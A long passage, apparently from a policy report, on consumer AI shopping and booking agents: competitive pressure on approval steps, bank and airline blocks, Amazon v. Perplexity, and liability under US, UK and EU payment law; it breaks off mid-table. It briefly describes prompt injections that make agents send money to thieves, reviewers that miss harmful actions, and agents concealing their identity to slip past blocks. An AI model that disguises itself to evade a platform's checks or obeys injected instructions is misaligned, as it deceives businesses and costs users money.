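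That could be a better way to supervise an agent that writes code, because a programmer can see it going wrong and undo the change. It would work less well for an agent that books flights overnight. People who dislike giving an agent so much freedom probably stop using it long before their 750th session, so the rise from 20% to 40% between new and experienced users overstates how much individual users' habits change.

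Anthropic also found that the longest 0.1% of turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though a typical turn lasted well under a minute. The increase was fairly steady, without a jump each time a new model came out. Anthropic takes this to mean that it came partly from users trusting the agent with bigger jobs, and not only from better models.

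Part of the demand for more freedom for agents comes from users, as they get used to an agent that seldom fails. This can happen without competition among developers, but competition gives developers a reason to respond quickly, since a programmer who is tired of approving requests can switch to another agent in an afternoon.

### What companies say about their rivals

Developers rarely say that competition made them remove an approval step. They have been more open about how it affects the larger decision of whether to stop developing a model that might be dangerous. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures its models need. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic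 would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

This argument is close to the reasoning in the earlier example of two developers who both release early. Every company in the race can use it, and it is convenient for those that want to continue anyway.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*: letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. The other two steps need rivals or governments to take part. A company could lose a great deal by slowing down alone, but it can admit evaluators without falling far behind.

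Neither decision was about how often a shopping agent should ask its user for approval. The decisions show that the people who run these companies believe competition limits how careful they can be. This makes it more plausible, but doesn't establish, that the same pressure has affected their consumer products. Embiricos attributed the change in Dots' settings to users' complaints, and Shah attributed Muse's delay to the need for better security. Competition could still affect OpenAI through users' complaints, because they matter more when users can easily switch to Muse for free.

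### Is it market pressure or better safeguards?

One sign of a race would be companies removing approval steps soon after a rival does, and that hasn't happened with purchases. From January 2026, OpenClaw's owners could let it do whatever they wanted. Meta copied much of the idea but added a second agent to check the first, delayed the launch, and still required approval for emails and purchases. OpenAI withheld a more persistent model even though Muse was near the top of the app charts. Companies that cared only about beating each other would have had little reason to make these decisions.

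But developers may have had another reason for keeping purchase approvals. As Hopper's Jo Lai told PhocusWire, many travel companies and financial institutions want a person to authorise a payment. A developer that needs their cooperation might keep asking users to approve purchases even if it would prefer not to.

Market pressure explains the launches better than it explains the rules on spending. Meta released Muse in the same week that its own staff were reporting serious failures, and OpenAI promised to relax Dots' settings within a month of releasing them. Careful companies also launch products with known bugs, because they would never launch if they waited to fix them all. But exposing private photos is serious enough that a company with no rivals might well have waited until it was sure the fix worked.

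The case that safeguards have improved is strongest where a developer has limited what an agent can do, as OpenAI has with the read-only research tools in Dots, or has hidden passwords and card numbers from the model. These measures reduce the damage from a mistake even if the model has poor judgement.

The case is weaker for automatic reviewers like Sentinel. Meta expects its safety systems to make Muse's mistakes "much less frequent", according to the company blog quoted in Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. Meta gave no figure with this claim for how often Sentinel lets a harmful action through. Anthropic published a rate of 17% for auto mode.

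So far, competition has probably affected when companies launch agents and how many accounts those agents can reach, but it hasn't removed the approval step before a purchase in Muse or Dots. OpenAI's plan to let users approve purchases in advance, within set limits, will be a better test of whether competition loosens developers' control. The plan depends on additional safeguards, according to Tyagi. If OpenAI publishes the rate of wrong or disputed purchases before it raises the limits, better safeguards would be a credible explanation for the looser control. If Meta offers the same feature a few weeks later and neither company publishes a rate, market pressure would be the more likely explanation.

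## Why do banks, airlines and shops refuse outside agents?

An agent can act for a user only where a bank, shop or airline lets it in, however much freedom the developer and user agree to give it. In autumn 2026, several large companies announced that they were refusing outside agents. All of them cited security, and most also stood to lose money or customers by letting the agents in.

### What each company refuses

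Amazon acted first, blocking Meta's agent Muse from September 20, twelve days after its launch, because Meta had declined to remove Amazon from it (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Three financial companies described their own blocks in October, according to National Law Review, and United Airlines followed in November.

| Company and date (2026) | What it refuses | What it still allows |
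|---|---|---|
| Amazon, September 20 | Muse's access to its store | Shopping without the agent |
| JPMorgan Chase, October 13 | Outside agents that log in as the customer, move money or pay bills | Read-only access to data such as balances |
| Charles Schwab, October 16 | Unauthorised agents that try to move clients' money | It is developing connections that let agents see information |
| Citigroup, October 16 | Outside agents that log in to an account or make transactions | Limited read-only access |
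| United Airlines, November 11 | Outside agents that book or change tickets without its permission | Planning with AI, and booking by a person |

The October dates are when the companies spoke publicly. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* reports that JPMorgan was already blocking agents when its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts about it. A fourth bank, Wells Fargo, chose to allow agents and make customers bear the risk under new contract terms.

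A customer can give an agent read-only access to a bank account by authorising a connector such as Plaid to pass it the account data. The agent can then warn that an electricity bill will overdraw the account, but the customer has to move the money.

United's rules are the broadest. According to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*, automated agents need the airline's written permission to use its website or app, even if the traveller has given them the password and watches them work. The ban also covers agents that book through travel agencies and comparison sites. Colhoun's *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings* adds that United may cancel such bookings without notice, though it will honour those made before November 11. United hasn't yet signed an agreement with any developer to authorise an agent.

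Accounts differ on whether agents may browse United's website. *United Is Banning AI Agents From Booking Flights* (Small, 2026) reports that Muse and Dots can still browse it to compare fares. Travel Noire reports that AI tools may help with research only if they stay off the site and the app. Travel Noire's account fits better with a rule that requires permission for access.

### When the bank can't tell agent from customer

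With credential sharing, an agent logs in with the customer's password, so the bank's systems give it all the customer's permissions and keep no separate record of what it did. Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay an $80 electricity bill, and a prompt injection makes it send $4,000 to a stranger. The bank's log shows the customer logging in and making a payment. The bank can't set a lower limit for the agent than for the customer, and afterwards it can't easily tell whether the customer, the agent or a thief sent the money.

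National Law Review adds that this kind of login defeats multi-factor authentication, the second check that banks use to confirm a customer's identity. A code sent to the customer's phone proves little if the customer forwards it to the agent or lets the agent read their messages. Customers who get used to giving software their password are also easier targets for criminals who use fake agents to collect passwords.

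Banks can recognise some agents. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the company blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move client money. That is very few for a large broker, but it includes only the attempts Schwab noticed.

The security argument applies more to shared passwords than to agents themselves. A bank could give an agent its own login, limited to paying three named companies up to $200 a month, and let the customer cancel it at any time. Standards such as OAuth, which lets one program use another with limited permission, already support part of this. The Paypers (2026) reports that JPMorgan says it wants secure connections for agents but has set no date for letting them act in accounts. An agent with its own login could still pay a fake $150 invoice, but the spending limit would cap the loss and the separate login would show who caused it.

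Amazon makes similar complaints about Muse. According to Constantin, Amazon says the agent doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta said at launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Both companies could be right about the passwords, because Meta could store them safely where the model can't see them, and Amazon could still object to Meta having them.

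### A declaration only the passenger can make

United gives a second reason, which doesn't apply to banks. At check-in, passengers must declare that their bags contain no explosives or other banned items, and United says that only a human can do this. An agent would be making the declaration without having seen the bag.

The declaration is a good reason to keep agents from completing check-in by themselves, but United's ban is much wider. Buying a ticket weeks earlier doesn't involve the declaration, and at check-in an agent could hand over the screen when the question appears, as Operator did for passwords. United's rules also ban agents that work under the traveller's supervision, even if the traveller is ready to answer the question personally. United said that automated actions could violate federal rules, but didn't say that regulators had prohibited agents from booking.

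### Cheap deposits and another middleman

Many households leave money in checking accounts that pay almost no interest, and banks use these cheap deposits to fund loans. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move savings from accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. A customer with $10,000 would gain $320 to $490 a year. People can already move their money by hand, but many never get round to it, whereas an agent that checks the balance every night would move it for them.

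National Law Review repeats an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year, without naming its source. At Slok's interest rates, depositors would gain that much if they moved roughly $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion. The cost to banks could be higher if they had to pay more interest to customers who stayed, or lower if most people kept a large balance in checking. Investors seem to have taken the threat seriously. According to The Paypers, bank shares came under pressure in September as Muse topped the app charts.

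JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest. The bank evidently doesn't object to software moving a customer's savings if the bank runs the software. Security is a fair reason to treat outside software differently, since the bank can monitor and limit its own tool. But the bank can also choose where Smart Cash sends the money, while an outside agent might send it to a competitor.

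Limiting agents to read-only access does little to stop a bank from losing deposits. An agent that can see an idle $8,000 can still tell the customer that moving it would earn about $300 a year, and the customer can make the transfer in a few minutes. A bank that cared only about keeping deposits would therefore have reason to block read-only access too, or make it expensive, and JPMorgan did move to charge companies like Plaid for data in an earlier dispute. If security were the only concern, banks would have reason to publish conditions that outside agents could meet. Their behaviour so far is consistent with a mix of both motives.

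United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, was open about his commercial motive at an event in Chicago: "I don't want to create another middleman." Airlines already depend on search engines, comparison sites and travel agencies for customers. JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines worry that AI intermediaries could eventually ask for payment, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking*. A 3% fee on the $620 Lisbon fare would cost the airline $18.60, perhaps for a passenger who would have booked directly.

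Searches also cost airlines money, according to the aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. A person might check a fare ten times before buying, while an agent that checks it every hour for a month makes 720 searches and buys at most one ticket.

United has seen few bookings by agents so far, so Kirby is mostly trying to prevent a future problem. A ban is easier to introduce before customers come to rely on agents.

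Other travel companies want to offer agents on their own terms. Airbnb plans to start releasing its own travel agent in the first half of 2027, and OpenAI has bought Odessia, a start-up whose agent planned and booked trips, according to PYMNTS. Southwest Airlines launched a ChatGPT plugin on October 6 that lets people search for and compare flights in the chat, then pay on Southwest's website. Southwest's approach is closer to United's policy than it first appears, because a person still completes the purchase and Southwest still deals with its customer directly.

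Reports on Delta conflict. National Law Review lists it among the companies that have shut agents out, while Small says both Delta and American have signalled that agents can book in certain circumstances.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's longest fight over agents is with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent called Assistant. Amazon sued on November 4, 2025, accusing Perplexity of letting Assistant into customers' accounts without disclosing that it was an agent, and of ignoring requests to stop. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising, which agents "don't have eyeballs to see".

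Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a district court barred Assistant from Amazon's site until it could decide the case. About a week later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on August 4.

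Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the August ruling depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, and the user's computer carries them out on Amazon's site. Because Perplexity never contacted Amazon's servers itself, the court held that the user had accessed them with Perplexity's help.

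The same court had ruled the other way in an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). It held that Facebook could shut out Power Ventures even though users had willingly shared their passwords with that company, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In that case, however, Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

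This distinction could matter a lot for Muse and Dots, which run on computers in data centres. If Meta's computer contacts Amazon directly, Meta may have less protection than Perplexity. Cooley warns that agents carry more legal risk if they don't go through the user's computer. Such a rule has little to do with safety, since an agent can buy the wrong thing whether it runs on a laptop or in a data centre.

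The court also considered what harm Amazon would suffer while the case continued. One claim was that Assistant might not choose the best product or price, which the court found weak and abstract. It wasn't convinced by Amazon's cybersecurity concerns either. This somewhat undermines Amazon's security case, although the judges were ruling on a temporary order, using evidence from early in the case.

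MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10. Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that the district judge trimmed the amended lawsuit on December 1 but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. No court has yet made a final decision on whether Perplexity broke the law.

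The August ruling left open claims for breach of contract, and it doesn't stop Amazon from blocking agents by technical means. Amazon's message to Muse's users cites its conditions of use, which every customer has agreed to.

### Who should decide whether an agent may enter?

An Amazon spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, saying such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But a customer who sends the agent Muse to Amazon already has an account there and could place the same order by hand. Zhang and Xu (2026) therefore ask in *Delegation Rights* whether people may choose to use their existing accounts through software.

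They define a delegation right narrowly. The agent acts in the user's name and may do only what the user could do, and the user can withdraw the right at any time. The right doesn't cover scraping data, defeating CAPTCHAs or getting around other security. Their model has three parties: the user, the agent's provider and the platform (the shop or bank that runs the account). Each party invests time or money in making delegation work, and then they bargain over the gains.

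An invented example shows why the order matters. A developer would have to spend $6 million to make its agent reliable on one bank's site, and the finished agent would create $10 million of value in total for the users, the developer and the bank.

Under platform control, a bank may refuse any agent. Suppose an agent costs $6 million to build and creates $10 million in value. Once the developer has spent the $6 million, the bank can threaten to block the agent unless it gets a share of the value. If the two sides split the $10 million equally, the developer and its users receive $5 million, which is less than the agent cost. A developer that expects this won't build the agent, even though it would create $4 million more than it cost. Economists call this hold-up. A contract signed in advance could help, but it would have to cover future website redesigns, security holes and abilities that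 agents don't have yet.

When users control access, the bank can't refuse the agent. Suppose the agent would create $8 million in value without the bank's help and $10 million with it. The two sides then bargain only over the additional $2 million. If they split it equally, the developer and its users end up with $9 million, so the agent is worth building.

Suppose the agent also leads to $3 million of fraud losses, which $1 million of safety work would prevent. The developer and its users bear only $0.5 million of those losses, and the bank and other people bear the rest. The safety work would cost the developer $1 million but save it and its users only $0.5 million, so the developer skips it.

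Zhang and Xu propose a third arrangement, certified delegation. A platform would have to admit any agent that met set conditions, such as clear authorisation by the user, records that others can audit, limits on how often it visits the site, and adequate security. The platform could refuse any other agent. In the example, the developer would do the safety work because it needs the certificate.

| Who controls access | What the developer does | Net gain to developer and users | Net gain to everyone |
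|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | Doesn't build the agent | $0 | $0 |
| The user | Builds it without the safety work | $2.5 million | $1 million |
| The user, if the agent has a certificate | Builds it with the safety work | $2 million | $3 million |

The ranking depends on the size of the fraud losses. If they were $5 million, user control would leave society $1 million worse off than having no agent, so the bank's refusal would be better. Zhang and Xu also expect the best arrangement to vary. They cite the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity as one in which agents could save shoppers a lot of searching. They see a stronger case for platform control in messaging apps, where an agent also reads what other people wrote to its user.

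Certification works only if somebody can check the conditions reliably and cheaply. In the example, the developer wouldn't build the agent if a certificate cost more than $2 million. A test could confirm that the agent keeps a log and stays within its rate limit, but could not easily show that it never misleads a stranger. A certificate might also be out of date after the next model update. The paper's simulations illustrate the mechanism with chosen values and don't estimate the size of the gains.

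In practice, United and the banks control whether outside agents can use their platforms, and they could permit them later. The Ninth Circuit has weakened one legal means of enforcing that control, but it has not given users a right to send an agent.

### What sellers do when agents get in

A seller that allows agents can still change its prices and terms to recover what it loses to them. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulates this in a car rental market where language models play the renters, their assistants and six rental companies.

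Each company charged about $70 a day plus two avoidable fees. One, of up to $15, applied if the renter didn't refuel the car before returning it, a task no software can do for them. The other, of up to $12, paid for an extra that the company had preselected and the renter could cancel online before a deadline. Half of the 200 renters received an assistant, and a tenth could never receive one. Huang and Xiao ran each market with companies that could change their terms and with companies that couldn't, to separate the effect of the assistants from the companies' response.

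Without an assistant, renters cancelled the extra in time on 36% of rentals, although they read the terms on most days. With an assistant that could cancel for them, the rate was 97%. Assistants also made sure their users booked a car. About one in six unassisted renters failed to book one and had to pay $120 for taxis.

Across 30 markets, assisted renters spent $13.70 less a day when the companies kept their terms, and $8.70 less after the companies adapted by raising daily rates by an average of $4.40 and cutting fees. Of that $8.70, $5 came from cheaper rentals and $3.70 from fewer days without a car.

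Renters without assistants might have paid for the assistants' savings through the higher daily rate. A simpler version of the market, with fixed rules for everyone's behaviour, predicted that they would pay $3.60 more a day. In the main simulation, they paid only $0.40 more, which was within the margin of error, because the lower fees benefited them too. But in another version, where the companies faced renters who didn't read the terms, people without assistants paid $5.60 more. Who pays for the savings therefore depends largely on how sellers set their fees.

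Accepting cancellations only by phone was the simplest and most effective defence. Under that rule, assisted renters cancelled at most 13% of rentals in time. A shop doesn't need to ban agents if it can prevent them from carrying out the profitable part of the transaction.

The simulated renters were poor stand-ins for real people. They opened the terms on about 83% of days, while field studies found that at most 1% of real shoppers open a software licence. Renters whose assistants could only give advice also cancelled in time on 93% of rentals, nearly the same share as renters whose assistants could cancel for them. Many real people would probably read the advice and forget to act on it, so read-only access would preserve less of an agent's value than the simulation suggests.

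### Less latitude, or better disguises?

For most people, the refusals probably reduce how much an agent can do unsupervised. Muse and Dots are made by large companies that banks and airlines can identify, negotiate with and sue. Their typical user who gets an error message will book the flight personally, which takes only a few minutes once the agent has found the fare. In effect, United and JPMorgan have added an approval step that neither the developer nor the user can switch off.

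The banks block agents from logging in to accounts, but a customer can presumably still have an agent pay a shop by card. A customer who wants an agent to manage savings can make one transfer by hand to a bank that admits agents. The first bank would then lose both the deposit and the risk, but the agent would have as much freedom as if the first bank had admitted it.

Some users will try to get around the blocks. A person with technical skills can run OpenClaw at home and give it their bank password, so that it logs in from their usual computer and internet connection. Such an agent is harder to detect than Muse, and potentially more dangerous because it has no separate spending limit and no company is watching for errors. Schwab's weekly count of blocked attempts leaves out agents that pass for the customer, so it can't be used to measure how common this is.

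Blocking can also discourage honesty. Suppose a shop blocks every agent that identifies itself but catches only 30% of those that don't. An agent would then get through 70% of the time if it hid what it was, and never if it identified itself. Meta says it is developing Poppy, a protocol for identifying to companies the agents that act for their customers. Developers have little reason to adopt such a protocol if companies use it mainly to turn agents away.

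People are probably most likely to resort to workarounds when a task recurs and no authorised route exists. Few will share a password to save five minutes on one flight, but someone who wants an agent to move money every week may well do so, because read-only access doesn't allow transfers. A bank that offered a limited login for small transfers would take on some risk, but it would give these customers a reason to stop sharing their passwords.

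## Can liability, payment rules and law correct the incentive?

If an agent gets into an account and sends money to the wrong place, its developer has less reason to prevent such mistakes when users pay for them. In autumn 2026, several large banks rewrote their terms so that the customer pays, while a few payment companies offered to cover some losses.

### Terms that leave the user with the bill

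Wells Fargo lets customers use outside agents, and on November 24, 2026, it added a Section 15 on such agents to its online agreement. Its notice, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, tells customers that requests made through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The section itself is stricter. According to Realtid's *Bankerna*, it makes customers responsible even when an agent exceeds its instructions, and the bank has no duty to check an agent's authority.

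Customers also have to withdraw an agent's access in time, keep proof that they did so, and show it to the bank on request. They can grant and withdraw access outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see it happen, as a Wells Fargo spokesperson told American Banker. But few people keep evidence of having switched something off. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop and it carried on.

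The bank already had a similar rule for human helpers. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for transactions by people they have appointed, "including those you did not want or intend". But each of those people needs their own username and password, and the customer can restrict some of them to viewing the account. An agent using the customer's own password has no such limits, so the same rule can cost the customer more.

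Under JPMorgan Chase's new agreement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, customers who give an agent access authorise everything it does, National Law Review reports. Chase blocks outside agents, so this term matters mostly for agents that get past the block.

Citi's terms make customers responsible even if somebody hacks their AI agent, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. The terms don't apply to Citi's own AI tools, so an outside agent is a bigger financial risk for a Citi customer than the bank's own, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

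Target changed its terms on March 22, 2026, for shoppers who use an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Purchases by the agent are "considered transactions authorized by you", TechSpot reports. Futurism's *Damaged Goods* reports that shoppers must review what the agent does and promptly report anything they think is unauthorised. Target also doesn't guarantee that an agent "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances", according to ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms.

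Target's shoppers can cut off the agent's access in their account settings, so Target has its own record of when they did. Its terms are also less harsh than a bank's because shoppers can return most wrong purchases, while someone who has sent $4,000 to a stranger usually has nothing to return.

Wells Fargo and Chase limit their terms to what the law allows. A bank's warning doesn't automatically override federal consumer protection (Black Enterprise, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*, 2026).

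### Regulation E and the shared password

Regulation E is the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. If a thief uses a stolen bank card and the customer reports the loss within two business days, the customer generally loses no more than $50. Reporting it later can raise the limit to $500 or more. The bank can hold the customer liable only if it has told them about these rules and whom to notify, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

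These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. In the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, an unauthorised transfer is one that meets two conditions:

- someone other than the consumer initiated it "without actual authority";
- the consumer received no benefit from it.

A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised, however, if the consumer "furnished" an access device to the person who made it and hadn't already told the bank that this person was no longer authorised. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's version of the rule defines an access device as a "card, code, or other means of access" (CFPB), which covers a password.

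Suppose a customer gives an agent their bank password, tells the agent on Monday to stop, and tells the bank on Wednesday. If the agent transfers $900 on Tuesday, the exception in Regulation E probably leaves the customer with the loss, because the bank had not yet been notified. This explains why Wells Fargo's terms emphasize notice so heavily. It is more doubtful that a bank may also demand proof that the agent received the instruction, because the exception mentions only notice to the bank.

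Legal commentators disagree about how settled the law is. Realtid reports that neither regulators nor courts have decided whether an agent counts as a person to whom the customer gave access, while Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis for businesses, describes the question as largely settled in the banks' favour.

For plain errors, it may make little difference whether the agent is only a tool or the developer counts as the person who initiated the transfer. In the first case, the customer initiated the transfer by using the agent, and in the second, the customer gave the developer access. A customer whose agent books the wrong hotel has also received some benefit, because they have a hotel room.

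The uncertainty matters when a crime is involved. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if a criminal obtained the access device by fraud, so a customer who types a password into a fake agent should keep the usual protection. But if a prompt injection makes a genuine agent send $4,000 to a thief, the customer willingly gave access to the agent but never to the thief. A court could treat either the customer or the thief as having initiated the transfer. Hill (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that financial lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law.

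The customer's position also depends on how the agent pays.

| Payment method | Main US rule | Who probably bears the loss from an agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer with the customer's password | Regulation E, with the exception for people to whom the customer gave access | The customer |
| Wire transfer | The payment binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith | The customer |
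| Credit card | A $50 limit on unauthorised charges, plus a right to dispute goods that the buyer didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed | Often the shop |

A recent ruling may weaken the rule that excludes wires from the federal limits on a consumer's loss. Someone posing as bank staff took control of a Bank of America customer's phone during a video call and moved $106,000. The bank treated the transfers as wires, outside those limits. Dryhurst and Mezzino (2026) report in *BofA Ruling Opens Door To EFTA Online Wire Fraud Claims* that the court's decision makes claims possible under the federal law. No AI agent was involved, but taking over somebody's phone is quite similar to taking over their agent.

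Credit cards protect users better, partly at the expense of shops. Under the rules for card disputes, a buyer who dislikes what an agent chose has a reason to claim that the product wasn't as agreed. The card issuer credits the buyer after an investigation, and Mondaq expects the shop to bear the loss in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that when a cardholder calls a charge unauthorised, the shop can avoid the loss if it can prove that the cardholder authorised the payment. Without an accepted form of proof, shops may block agents. Refunds paid by shops also give the agent's developer no reason to be more careful.

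### When the user blames the developer

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form contracts. These are programs that act without a person reviewing each step. The airline can therefore probably hold the Lisbon user to a non-refundable fare that only the agent saw.

The act does let people cancel some transactions made by mistake. If an individual makes an error while dealing with another party's program, and the program gave them no chance to correct it, they can get out of the deal by reporting the error promptly and returning what they received. This might help a traveller who types the wrong date on a site without a confirmation page. The rule fits poorly when the traveller's own agent types the wrong date, because the traveller didn't make the error. Most airline sites also have a confirmation page,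 which the agent will have clicked through.

The user can then try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but the law on this is unsettled, according to Mondaq. Courts would have to rely on general principles about people who act for others, and look at what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist. In Mondaq's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all of the user's stated conditions but leaves only one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user could argue that the agent had no authority to buy a ticket nobody can use.

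By that reasoning, the Lisbon user would have a strong claim if the agent spent $1,700, because the request set a $1,500 limit. They would have a much weaker claim over the non-refundable fare, which the request didn't rule out. The less a user specifies, the less they can blame on the developer, but people use agents largely to avoid having to specify every detail.

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that the airline had negligently misled a customer through its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, which wasn't the airline's policy. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and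 fees.

A developer could face a similar claim if its agent told a user that a fare was refundable when it wasn't. But Moffatt's case was a small claim whose outcome doesn't bind other courts, and he had a screenshot of what the chatbot told him. An agent that gives its user false information is also easier to fault than one that makes a poor choice.

The tribunal's decision and the banks' terms both hold whoever uses a program responsible for what it does. This is easier to defend for Air Canada, which could test its chatbot or switch it off, than for a person using Muse. Meta can inspect Muse's error rate and retrain the model, but the user can't.

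### Britain and the European Union

The main British and European protections predate consumer agents, but they would treat some of these cases differently. EU payment law and its British counterpart generally require strong customer authentication for online payments, such as a fingerprint plus a registered phone. For most online purchases, the authentication must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. Small payments and some recurring ones can be exempt. These rules make it harder to build an agent that spends freely without its user's approval.

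These laws also let customers use licensed companies to start payments from their bank accounts. If such a payment is unauthorised, the bank must refund the customer promptly, and the company must compensate the bank if the company was at fault. These companies must carry insurance or a comparable guarantee. The rules give a developer that needs a licence a financial reason to prevent unauthorised payments. They don't help a user who regrets a payment they authorised, and a bank may argue that a customer who shared a password was grossly negligent.

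Shoppers in the EU and the UK can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so the user could return the wrong coffee machine. The right doesn't cover flights or hotel bookings for particular dates, so the Lisbon user couldn't rely on it.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injuries, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not a wrong booking that only costs money. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a separate proposal on liability for AI.

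The United States has no comparable system in force for outside companies that act in bank accounts. National Law Review reports that a 2024 federal rule would have required banks to share account data with companies that customers authorise, but a court in Kentucky stopped its enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House for review in August 2026. Open questions include who counts as a consumer's authorised representative. Officials also think the law may need to clarify who is liable when an agent's transaction goes wrong, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*.

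### Checking a payment against what the user approved

Payment companies are trying to prevent some disputes by linking each payment to the user's approval. In November 2026, The Paypers described a live booking in which an agent from the start-up Booked AI bought an airline ticket. It went like this:

1. The agent found a live offer from the airline through Travelport, which connects travel sellers with airlines.
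2. The customer confirmed the flight and the fare in the chat.
3. Mastercard's system let the agent pay with a token, a stand-in for the card number. The real number stayed in a vault run by another company, Basis Theory, and the agent never saw it.
4. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent linked the customer's approval to the payment, so that the payment could go ahead only if the details matched.
5. The airline took the payment itself and issued the ticket.

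Suppose the customer approves a $620 fare, but a hidden instruction on a web page causes the agent to try to pay $690 or buy a second ticket. The payment fails, and the customer must give a new approval. This check works even if the model doesn't detect the problem. The airline also deals directly with its customer, which may ease some airlines' fear of another middleman.

The check can't detect when a customer approves the wrong thing. Someone who confirms a flight to Lansing while thinking of Los Angeles will get a ticket to Lansing. Mastercard itself gives the example of an agent that takes "pants" in the British sense and orders underwear, though the price and the shop could both be correct. The November booking wasn't fully automated, since the customer approved the exact flight and amount.

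Google's Agent Payments Protocol allows for more delegation. Davis Wright Tremaine says it creates two digitally signed records. An Intent Mandate holds the user's instructions, such as "under $1,500, refundable flight". A Cart Mandate confirms the specific purchase, which the user has approved or the agent has made within those instructions. If the agent bought a non-refundable fare, the user could later prove that it broke the instructions. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, enforce the user's limits and keep records, according to Mondaq.

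These records show what the user wanted, but a dispute may also depend on what the shop offered. The Legal Context Protocol records the merchant's terms and what the agent agreed to, PYMNTS reports. It also requires a person to approve high-value or unfamiliar purchases. If a user asked for a holiday under $3,000, the record could show that the agent accepted a no-refund rule and bought insurance on its own. The approval requirement would probably apply to a $30,000 speaking slot, but perhaps not to fifty small orders from a familiar shop.

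Good records sometimes favour the developer. If the Lisbon user signed only "under $1,500", the record helps the developer show that the non-refundable fare was allowed. Users would have a reason to write longer instructions, which would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

If tapping "approve" makes the user liable for the whole loss, a developer may also find it cheaper to add an approval button than to reduce errors. Mondaq advises companies that a checkbox isn't enough and that the record should show what the consumer actually reviewed. A court that followed this advice might hold the user to the price and dates on the approval screen, but not to a cancellation rule three pages later.

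### Who pays for the refund?

Some companies have offered to cover part of the loss. American Express announced in 2026 that it "will protect eligible customers from charges related to AI agent error", CBS News reports. The offer applies to purchases made through specified agents, whose identity American Express verifies.

Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe. The protections Meta lists for Link are free cover for lost or damaged items and for price drops, free returns, and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. The list doesn't include agent error. The return guarantee might still help someone whose agent bought the wrong coffee machine, but it's less clear that it would help with the wrong flight.

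Refunds change how much checking a user wants to do. In the earlier booking example, where a mistake cost $400, hands-off use was cheaper than approvals when the error rate was below about 2.1%. Suppose someone else refunds half of every loss, so a mistake costs the user $200.

| Way of booking | User's time | User's share of expected losses | User's total |
|---|---|---|---|
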